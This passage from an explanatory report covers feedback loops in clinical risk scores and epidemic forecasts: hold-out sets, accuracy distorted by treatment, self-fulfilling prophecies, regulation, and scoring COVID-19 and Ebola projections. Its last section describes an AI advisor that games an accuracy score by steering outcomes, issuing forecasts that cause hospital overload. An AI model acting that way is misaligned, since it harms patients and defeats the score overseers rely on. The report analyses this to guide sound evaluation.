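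The risk of pre-eclampsia was 2.35% for women in the hold-out set and 2.03% for women whose doctors had the updated score, which means about 41 extra cases among the 12,700 women held out. Holding them out lets the other 387,000 women get an accurate score, which prevents about 1,240 cases compared with having no score. These figures are rough because the team didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with *n*. A second method gave a similar hold-out size of 13,300.

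Small populations have to hold out a much larger share of their patients. If the square-root rule held exactly, a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies over the five years would have to hold out nearly 1,300 of them, about a third. It would do better to share a model and a hold-out set with other hospitals.

### Whether withholding a score is ethical

The obvious objection to a hold-out set is that it deliberately keeps a useful risk score from doctors, who should use everything they know to help each patient. Researchers usually defend giving half the patients in a clinical trial a placebo on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether the drug works. That defence isn't available here, because people create a hold-out set to update a score they believe works, and they would have no reason to update it if it didn't.

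Chislett and colleagues reply that every alternative also harms someone. If a health service never updates the score, drift makes it less accurate for everyone, and if the service updates it naively, the patients whom the score helped most may lose their care. A hold-out set limits the harm to a small group, and for pre-eclampsia that harm is about one extra case for every 310 women. This is a good argument for a regulator, who is responsible for the whole population, but it is less convincing for a doctor, whose duty is to one patient. Chislett and colleagues accept that a benefit to the group may not justify holding people out without their consent.

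Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but the people who volunteer are likely to differ from those who don't. A model trained on them could be least accurate for the groups who volunteer least. Random selection without consent avoids this bias, but patients may reasonably expect their doctor to use an available score, and may lose trust in the health service if they find out theirs was withheld.

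A health service could instead hold out whole GP practices at random, so that no doctor would have to treat two similar patients differently. But care would then depend on where people live, and a few practices may not be typical of the country.

Whether a hold-out set is defensible depends more on how much patients could lose than on how they are selected. Chislett and colleagues think one could be defensible for SPARRA, which predicts admissions up to a year ahead and is only a small part of what a GP considers. They reject one for the Epic sepsis model, an alert system that every 15 minutes recalculates hospital patients' risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient could die because of a missing alert, and patients that ill cannot consent. A score that prompts life-saving treatment also changes outcomes a great deal, so a hold-out set tends to be hardest to justify for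 the models that most need one.

The objection is weaker when nobody has shown that a score helps. Liley and colleagues say the real-world benefit of SPARRA version 4 has yet to be evaluated. If Public Health Scotland introduced version 4 in randomly chosen practices first, comparing them with the practices still waiting would show whether it prevents admissions. The waiting practices could also serve as a hold-out set for version 5, provided their GPs didn't see version 3 scores in the meantime.

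## Judging a deployed model whose alerts change outcomes

Hospitals usually check a model in use by comparing its predictions with what then happened to patients. If doctors acted on the predictions, the result depends on how they responded as well as on how good the model is. Measured accuracy can fall because doctors saved patients the model predicted would die. It can also rise if a prediction of death led doctors to withhold treatment that would have saved the patient.

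### One alert and three responses

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of death. Under ordinary care, 80 of those 200 and 20 of the other 800 would die. The model therefore flags 80% of the patients who die and leaves 87% of the survivors unflagged. For a yes-or-no alert, AUROC is the average of those two figures if ties count as half, which gives 0.83. After launch, the results depend on how doctors respond to the alert.

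| Response to the alert | Deaths among the 200 flagged | Deaths among all 1,000 | AUROC after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors add an effective treatment | 20 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Doctors add a treatment that has no effect | 80 | 100 | 0.83 |
| Doctors withhold a treatment they would otherwise have given | 120 | 140 | 0.88 |

The model is the same in every row, yet its AUROC is highest where the most patients die. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die, is misleading in the same way. With the effective treatment it is only 10%, but treatment saved 60 of the 180 flagged patients who survived, so a manager would be wrong to conclude that nine alerts in ten are false alarms.

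### How effective treatment lowers measured accuracy

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect of alerts on outcomes with a published model that uses electronic health records. When the model flagged a patient who had not received treatment, they changed the record to "treated" with a chosen probability. If that patient later had the bad outcome, they erased it with a second probability, which represented how well the treatment worked. They then graded the model against the altered records. AUROC fell substantially as both probabilities approached 1, although the model's predictions had not changed.

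In further simulations, when alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes that the model flags) was off by about 40% of its true value, and positive predictive value by about 65%. With a 40% error, a model that catches 80% of deaths would appear to catch 48%.

Negative predictive value, a common measure, is the share of unflagged patients who avoid the outcome. It stays accurate under their assumptions because treatment that follows an alert doesn't affect those patients, and it is 97.5% in every row of the table. A fall in negative predictive value is therefore a sign of trouble, since successful treatment can't explain it. This check fails if staff neglect patients whom the model rates as low-risk, as Vaid and colleagues assumed in their intensive care simulation.

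A hospital that takes the apparent decline at face value may switch off a model that works, or resort to naive updating.

### A harmful model that stays accurate

Self-fulfilling forecasts can cause the opposite mistake, where a hospital keeps a harmful model because it looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest.

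The centre now treats patients with slow-growing tumours and turns away those with fast-growing tumours, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients it turns away die early, as the model predicted, but they would have lived longer with treatment.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 100 of the 200 patients survive and the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, only 80 survive, but the AUROC rises to 0.71.

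Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant partly to prevent over-treatment of patients with a poor outlook. The score may not harm anyone, since treatment may really be futile for those patients, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it does.

Their formal result covers a simple case. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether a tumour grows fast, and before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is good. If the treatment makes nobody worse off, AUROC can't fall after launch. Whether patients gain depends on what doctors did before:

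- If everyone used to receive the treatment, the model takes it away from some people, and anyone it would have helped is worse off.
- If no one used to receive it, the model gives it to some people, and anyone it helps is better off.

AUROC stays the same or rises in both cases. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past data, so a good score in testing before launch doesn't protect against harm. The harm also doesn't require an extreme treatment effect. In numerical experiments with a range of plausible effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

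An analyst who knows the earlier treatment policy could use these results to tell whether a change in AUROC is a good or bad sign. But in most hospitals, doctors were already treating some patients and not others, a case van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work.

They also proved that a model calibrated before launch can stay calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only for patients whose outcome doesn't depend on it. They concluded that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because withdrawing an ineffective treatment spares patients its side effects and leaves their survival as predicted. But a hospital that introduces a model to prevent deaths should expect its calibration to get worse.

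### Accuracy that depends on doctors' suspicions

A model can also score well by picking up on what doctors do when they are already worried. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, and a model that has learned that such orders often precede sepsis will then raise the patient's risk score. The prediction may be correct, but it comes too late to alert anyone.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an early version of the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when evaluators excluded predictions made after there was evidence that staff were planning treatment.

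Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could be one reason for low scores like this model's. Treatment might well explain part of the shortfall, but to push the AUROC below 0.5 on its own, it would have to leave flagged patients generally safer than unflagged ones, which is hard to believe. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding later predictions also changes which patients and moments the evaluation covers, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure how much the model's performance depended on doctors' judgment.

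The problem varies between versions of a model. An updated Epic model scored 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first relevant test or antibiotic order. Hospitals therefore need to repeat this check for each new version, using only the information staff would have when they most need a warning.

### Outcomes with and without the model

To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly selects which clinicians have access to the model. If every site will eventually get the model, introducing it at different times, in random order, allows a similar comparison.

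In a randomised trial published in 2024, Lin and colleagues tested an AI system in Taiwan that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors about patients at high risk of death. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small.

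Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. That makes it more plausible that the alerts caused the reduction, since they should have made little difference to other patients.

A trial like this can also test the model's accuracy fairly, because the control group serves as a hold-out set. If a hospital gave alerts to every doctor from the start, its only accuracy figure would be lowered by the treatment those alerts prompted, and it would have no way of knowing how many deaths it had avoided.

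If outcomes don't improve, we may not be able to tell why from the trial alone. Ansari and colleagues point out that doctors may distrust the alerts, or the condition may have no effective treatment. Recording what doctors did after each alert helps. If they changed nothing, a more accurate model probably wouldn't help, at least until they trust it.

A trial result also becomes less relevant as patients, treatments and staff habits change. A permanent control group would keep the evidence current, but withholding alerts is harder to justify once the model is part of normal care.

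### Adjusting for treatment when no one can withhold the alert

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how accurate the model would have looked if it had never prompted any treatment. The first step is to estimate how much the model changed the overall rate of the outcome:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share treated after launch) − (effect of treatment × share treated before launch)

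The effect of treatment is the average change in risk among the patients who received it in each period. The second step corrects the positive predictive value:

corrected value = observed value − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose that in the table's first row, no one received the treatment before launch and all 200 flagged patients received it afterwards. The treatment cut their risk of death from 40% to 10%, a change of −30 percentage points. The model's effect on the overall death rate is therefore −0.30 × 0.20 = −0.06, or 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.10 + 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40, which matches the original figure. Similar formulas recover the sensitivity and specificity, and applying them at different alert thresholds gives a corrected AUROC.

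The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes treatment look less effective than it is. If an analyst put the effect at −20 percentage points instead of −30, the corrected value would be 30%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

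The method therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The analyst has data on everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome. No one can confirm this from the data.
- The model affects patients only through its alerts, and the alerts affect them only through the recorded treatment. An alert that also led nurses to check a patient more often would break this assumption.
- The effect of treatment has stayed the same, if the analyst estimated it in an earlier period. Ansari and colleagues suggest checking this over time.
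- The outcome is either yes or no, and each patient gets one prediction per hospital stay. This rules out models that keep recalculating a patient's risk, such as the Epic sepsis model.

In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, even when another new test was also prompting treatment. But a simulation can't show whether a real hospital records everything that influences its doctors' decisions. A randomised trial of the treatment can provide a more reliable estimate of its effect, if the trial's patients resemble the hospital's.

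Adding treatment as an input to the prediction model is simpler, and Vaid and colleagues found that it helped in their simulation. Ansari and colleagues warn that it can make matters worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients whom treatment has just made safer.

### A 42% fall in waiting times

Announcements about hospital AI often compare waits before and after a change. In October 2026, the King Faisal Specialist Hospital and Research Centre in Riyadh announced that the time between arriving at its emergency department and seeing a doctor had fallen by about 42% (KFSH, 2026). In the same announcement, it described an AI system that now forecasts emergency demand 24 hours ahead instead of 12. Daily visits had risen by about 8.5% since 2022, so a drop in patient numbers can't explain the shorter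 wait.

The shorter wait is good for patients, but the forecasts may not have caused it. In a release the day before, KFSH (2026) described technology as only part of the solution to long waits for a bed. The hospital had also begun admitting stable patients directly from outpatient clinics, discharging people earlier in the morning, and speeding up prescriptions, laboratory tests and scans. Any of these changes could have freed beds and staff in the emergency department without a forecast.

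The "before" period is also unclear, because the October announcement gives no starting date for the 42% fall. According to KFSHRC (2024), the hospital had opened its patient-flow command centre in September 2021 and was already using AI to predict patient numbers by October 2024. Both periods in the comparison may therefore have had forecasts.

The size of a reported improvement can depend heavily on the starting point. The hospital says that the median wait for a bed fell by 75%, from over 13 hours in 2023 to 3.2 hours in mid-2025. But in October 2023, KFSH&RC (2023) announced that bed waits had already fallen from 32 hours to six. These may be different measures. If they are the same, the fall to 3.2 hours would be 90% from 32 hours, or 47% from six.

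The hospital could test the longer forecast by giving managers the 24-hour version in some weeks and the 12-hour version in others, in random order. Crowding can carry over from one week to the next, so an analyst might ignore the first day or two after each switch. The comparison would isolate the benefit of the extra 12 hours' notice, the change the hospital announced.

### Legal duties on feedback loops

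The EU's AI Act directly addresses feedback loops only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence these systems' later inputs, and they must take measures against any loops that remain.

Many hospital models may fall outside the feedback-loop duty. Developers often freeze a model and refit it every few years, as with Scotland's emergency admission score. Such a model doesn't obviously "continue to learn", although naive updating creates the same kind of loop. The duty doesn't apply to a model that never learns again, even if its alerts change outcomes.

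Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, and requires their instructions to state their accuracy. A developer who monitors only raw accuracy could therefore appear to fall short because the alerts are preventing the outcomes they predict. Reporting accuracy among patients whose doctors saw no alert, where such data exist, would avoid this problem.

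Whether a hospital tool counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for. Emergency triage systems may qualify, according to draft Commission guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A risk score that guides an individual patient's treatment can also qualify if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

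Forecasts of beds and staffing probably fall outside the high-risk rules. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a summary of EU guidance on medical software, lists hospital administration and scheduling software as usually not a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, adds that tools used solely for non-safety aspects of "service efficiency" are not safety components, but a system whose failure would endanger health is one. A forecast that a hospital relied on to staff intensive care might seem to fit that description, but it would normally also have to be part of a product that EU safety law covers, and most bed forecasts stand alone.

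The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

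In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes future changes to the model, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the FDA's 2023 principles for such plans and found that the monitoring seemed to focus mostly on predictive performance.

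A plan that allowed retraining whenever accuracy fell could therefore permit naive updating in advance. A safer plan would require the maker to find out first whether treatment had caused the fall, and to test the new version on patients whose doctors had not seen the old version's alerts.

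## Scoring pandemic forecasts after governments and the public have acted

A hospital can test a model by hiding its alerts from some doctors and comparing the results, but nobody can hide a pandemic forecast from half a country. Anyone who scores one has only a single outcome to compare it with, and governments and the public may already have changed that outcome by acting on the forecast. The best-known dispute over how to score such a forecast concerns the projections that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020.

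### What the Imperial College report projected

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated people in Great Britain and the United States as they mixed at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. For Great Britain, the simulations gave these results:

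| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation (isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing for people over 70) | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression (isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, closure of schools and universities) | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

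The range for suppression depends on how many new critical care cases a week would lead the government to impose distancing and closures. With no measures, the projected toll for the United States was 2.2 million deaths.

Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths if neither the government nor the public responded. They called that scenario unlikely because people would probably protect themselves without orders, so the figure was a projection rather than a forecast. But they didn't simulate what would happen if the public took precautions and the government did nothing, so ministers couldn't learn from the report how many deaths their own orders would prevent.

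### How the report may have changed the epidemic

In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) write that the report may have acted in Britain through scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. They describe its influence on advice and policy as well documented and on individuals as more speculative. But there is less evidence of its influence on advice than they imply.

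On 9 March, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers to choose a combination of measures from a list. It first discussed the Imperial modelling on 16 March, and two days later it recommended a single measure, closing schools. Jonathan Birch, whose account van Basshuysen and colleagues follow, suggests that some members had not previously realised how far demand for critical care would exceed supply. This explanation is conjecture, and the advice may also have changed because the epidemic was getting worse over the same days.

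The effect on policy is better documented. The government abandoned its mitigation strategy on the day the report appeared, and over the next few days it introduced almost all the measures the team had recommended. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy in the preceding weeks, so comparing policy before and after publication would date the influence too late.

Nobody knows what the government would have done without the report. In *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020) credit it with a tremendous impact in Britain and the United States, but also note that Italy's epidemic had just worsened. Ferguson and colleagues had settled on suppression only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and from British hospitals led them to double their estimate of critical care demand. Ministers might have reacted to the same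 data without a model.

The evidence is weakest for individual behaviour. People who saw the projections in the news may have cut their contacts by more than the rules required. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite studies that found people in many places reduced their contacts before governments ordered them to. Orders therefore can't account for the whole fall in contacts, but news of deaths in Italy could have had the same effect as a projection.

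### How the forecast hubs keep score

Short-range forecasts have left a much larger record, because forecasters submitted them every week in a fixed format. By May 2022, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A European hub opened in March 2021. Both hubs scored forecasts one to four weeks ahead and combined the teams' submissions into a single forecast, called the ensemble. Their baseline model assumed that the latest weekly figure would continue, with a range around it.

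Suppose a team forecasts 100 deaths next week, with a 95% range of 80 to 120. The interval score grades the range:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Here α is the stated chance of a miss, which is 0.05 for a 95% range, and lower scores are better. If 110 people die, the score is 40, the width of the range. If 130 die, the score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. A more cautious range of 60 to 140 would score 80 in both cases, which is 40 points worse when the narrow range contains the death toll and 360 points better when it misses by 10 deaths.

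The hubs' main measure, the weighted interval score, combines several ranges with the error of the middle forecast:

weighted score = [½ × error of the middle forecast + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (number of ranges + ½)

If the team also gave a 50% range of 90 to 110, its weighted score would be 4.4 after 110 deaths and 20.4 after 130. A rival who forecast 100 with no range would score 10 and 30.

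Like other proper scoring rules, the weighted interval score rewards honesty only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone.

### The record for deaths, cases and hospital admissions

Forecasts of deaths were the most reliable. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of US deaths, including the ensemble and the baseline, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes. Of the individual models, nine were no better than the baseline, and three had 95% ranges that contained only about a third of outcomes. The ensemble was the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. That is more useful to an official who has to pick one forecast in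 advance.

Cases were much harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only the ensemble and seven teams' models beat the baseline at state level between July 2020 and December 2021. Fewer than half of outcomes fell within 95% ranges while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last published set, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

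The European hub collected forecasts of both cases and deaths, so the two can be compared directly. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over a year and evaluated 29 of the models. For cases, the ensemble's typical score relative to the baseline worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, barely better than assuming no change. For deaths, it worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. An infected person usually infects others within a week, so a four-week forecast of cases depends on several rounds of infection that have yet to happen. Deaths follow infection after longer and more variable delays, which smooths out sudden changes.

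The longest record of forecasting hospital admissions comes from influenza. The CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge since the 2013–14 season, and admissions have been its target since 2021–22 (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*). In 2021–22, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. The next season's figures were 86% and 78%, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which also found that accuracy fell when admissions were changing quickly. A hospital that staffed to the top of the four-week range would have been short of staff more often than a 95% range implies.

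### Errors at turning points

The hubs' forecasts were worst when a wave was starting or ending, which is when planners most need a forecast. In the US waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of those waves, including ones in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

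The errors made while deaths were rising are evidence against feedback as the main cause. If forecasts of rising deaths had frightened people into staying at home, fewer people would have died than the models forecast, but more did. Also, because of the delay between infection and death, any reaction to a forecast has little time to change the number of deaths in the next fortnight.

Forecasts that overshoot a peak are harder to interpret. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australian forecasts from 2020 to 2022 tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, although the actual peaks fell within the forecasts' stated ranges. Public and government responses to the forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would a model that extends a rising trend.

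Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, simulated an epidemic with two waves, in which nobody could read a forecast. An ordinary statistical model still did worse before the second peak than a version that scaled its forecasts down. The scaled version multiplies each forecast by

e^(−θ × total of the forecasts so far)

so that larger forecasts shrink more, as they should if the virus is running out of people to infect. The team estimated θ from the model's past errors. When they applied the same correction to the US hub's COVID-19 ensemble, its error fell by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

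A forecaster can use this correction without knowing why epidemics change course. But no one can tell from θ whether forecasts changed the epidemic, because past errors would look much the same whether people had become immune or had reacted to an alarming forecast.

### Forecasting models that AI systems write

Both American hubs now receive forecasts from many teams each week, and AI systems can write competitive models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, scores it on past data and rewrites it, often hundreds of times. ERA can return to any earlier version if further changes stop improving the results.

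The team tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, about 10% better than the hub ensemble's 29. Many of its best programs were hybrids of methods that human teams had already submitted. One successful hybrid started from seasonal averages and used machine learning to model short-term departures from them.

The test was retrospective, which gave ERA an advantage. The hub's teams forecast from the figures available each week, while ERA used the data as they stood in May 2025. Hospitals may have revised some of the weekly figures by then. Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble, but that comparison covers forecasts from only three dates.

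On a flu forecasting task, replacing ERA's language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its score from 93 to 73 (lower is better). These scores come from the data that guided the search, so the improvement on a new season might be smaller.

A live season is a fairer test because forecasters must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists a model from a team called Google Science AI among the flu hub's contributors, and CDC (2026) still plotted it at the end of May. Other researchers use a language model inside the forecast itself. Mao and colleagues, for example, had one predict which contacts French people would keep.

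A better score on past seasons doesn't make a model safer to act on, because searching for the lowest error, like naive updating, builds in the effects of people's responses to earlier forecasts.

### The Ebola projections of 2014

A similar argument arose over Ebola in West Africa. In September 2014, the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million cases including unreported ones. By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000. The fair comparison is with the 550,000, since both figures count only reported cases. That projection was nearly 30 times too high as a description of what happened.

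The CDC had also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The steep fall in cases was therefore within the range of its scenarios.

The dates make it hard to establish that the CDC's alarming projections led to the American military deployment, or that the deployment turned the epidemic. President Obama announced the deployment a week before the CDC published its projections, although officials may have seen them in draft. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, and American troops didn't open their first treatment units there until November. Safer burials and families' own precautions may have done more to reduce cases, and people who had watched their neighbours die did not need a projection to persuade them to take precautions.

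### Whether a failed forecast was a successful warning

Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the Imperial model to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks the doctor incompetent. They argue that a model can likewise succeed by changing the course of an epidemic, even if this makes its predictions look worse.

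Critics complained that such models were too pessimistic. Another objection is that the comparison with a doctor excuses any error, because modellers can say they were right if half a million people die and that their warning worked if 40,000 die. No death toll would then count against the model, and a modeller who exaggerates could take credit whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen.

The comparison also makes the modellers' forecasts seem better supported than they were. Doctors know from long records how often heart attacks killed earlier patients who kept smoking, but in March 2020 no country had let COVID-19 run its course.

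Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the lower death toll does not show that the model failed, because the projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would act, and almost everybody did. By acting, the government helped to determine which of the report's scenarios would come closest to reality. The researchers also say that people may consider a model's influence when they judge it afterwards, but they use the term "wishful modelling" for designing a model to be influential, which they say modellers must not do.

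This reply is sound, but it shows only that the death toll didn't refute the projection. Someone could defend a projection of five million deaths in the same way. To call the warning a success, we need evidence that the danger was real and that the warning changed what people did.

A warning can also make the next one less effective. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that controversy over the Imperial projections may have made the British government more reluctant to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when SAGE was calling for one. They give no direct evidence for this.

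### Four checks on a claim of successful warning

Someone who wants to test such a claim can make four checks.

1. Did the action come in time? Take the date on which people acted and add the usual delay before an infection shows up in the outcome. Any error before then must have another cause.
2. How good was the model under the policies that governments adopted? Use the published scenario closest to what happened, or rerun the original model with the real policies. A poor match between scenario and policy can still distort the score, as it did in the evaluation of the Scenario Modeling Hub.
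3. What happened in places that acted differently? If action prevented the projected outcome, places that did less should have come closer to it.
4. Are the errors in the right direction? People who act on an alarming forecast make it too high. A forecast that was too low may have lulled people into taking risks, which is also feedback, but it can't have been a successful warning.

The Imperial projections for Britain are a good case to work through, because the report contains scenarios both with and without action.

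On 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. Without any action, the epidemic would have taken about three months to peak, so there was time to prevent most of the projected deaths. It is less clear which action reversed the epidemic's growth. Ferguson and colleagues expected measures to affect hospital cases after two to three weeks, which would be 6 to 13 April for the stay-at-home order. Admissions in England peaked at the start of April, which suggests that the earlier advice and people's own precautions were responsible for much of that reversal. However, the report's assumptions also imply an average of only about ten days from infection to admission. If so, the order could have had some effect by 2 April.

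By late March, Britain had something close to all four suppression measures in place. For that scenario, under its main assumption about how fast the virus spread, the report projected at most 39,000 deaths over two years. The UK had about 40,000 deaths by the end of June 2020 and more than 160,000 by March 2022. The later deaths are a poor test of the model because governments relaxed the rules and more contagious variants arrived. Neither change explains the first 40,000 deaths. A likelier explanation is that the virus was already more widespread in March, or spreading faster, than the team had assumed.

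Van Basshuysen and colleagues mention a proposal by Friedman and colleagues to grade such models on the projected difference between acting and not acting. This suits the report's purpose, but the difference depends on how many people would have died without action, which can be estimated only roughly and only by comparison with other places.

Sweden kept most schools open and never ordered people to stay at home. Scaled to Sweden's population, the scenario with no action implies about 80,000 deaths, but Sweden had about 5,500 by the end of June 2020. This suggests that Britain without a lockdown would have had far fewer than 510,000 deaths in its first wave. It doesn't show what would have happened with no action at all, because the Swedish government banned large gatherings and many Swedes cut their contacts voluntarily. Norway, which closed its schools in mid-March, had about 250 deaths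 in a population half the size of Sweden's, which favours early restrictions. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the countries also differed in how many infected travellers had arrived before anyone acted.

The number of deaths projected under no action was far above the actual toll, as expected if people heeded a warning or became frightened for any other reason. The number projected under suppression was too low, and the public's reaction to an alarming report can't explain that error because it would have reduced deaths.

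The defence therefore applies to the forecast of 510,000 deaths, though Sweden's experience suggests that voluntary caution would have prevented many of them without any orders. It doesn't apply to the suppression scenario, which would have led a planner to expect about as many deaths in Britain over two years as occurred in the first four months.

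## Setting the terms for an AI system that advises decision-makers

Forecast hubs use accuracy scores to compare teams after the event. Developers use them to train AI systems, and a hospital might use them to choose which system to buy. An AI advisor whose forecasts affect the outcome can improve its score by steering the outcome instead of forecasting better. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, points out that training for accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two ways of improving a score.

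### How a worse outcome can earn a better score

Suppose family doctors read a hospital's published forecast of overload. When they expect the hospital to fill up, they send in borderline patients early, while there are still beds, and those patients help to fill it. If the forecast chance of overload is 50%, few doctors do this, and the hospital is overloaded in half of the weeks with that forecast. If it is 95%, many do, and the hospital is overloaded in 95% of the weeks with that forecast, so both forecasts are correct.

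The two forecasts have very different expected Brier scores. A forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 95% has a penalty of 0.0025 in the 95% of weeks with an overload and 0.9025 in the rest, which averages 0.0475. An advisor that issues whichever forecast has the lower expected penalty will therefore choose 95%, and overloads will nearly double, although a calibration check would find nothing wrong.

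The average penalty for a correct forecast of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the advisor scores best when the outcome is most predictable. A 5% forecast of overload would score exactly as well as a 95% forecast if it were also correct, but in this example the predictable outcome is the bad one, overload.

Often the best-scoring forecast isn't even correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it forecasts a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

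*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

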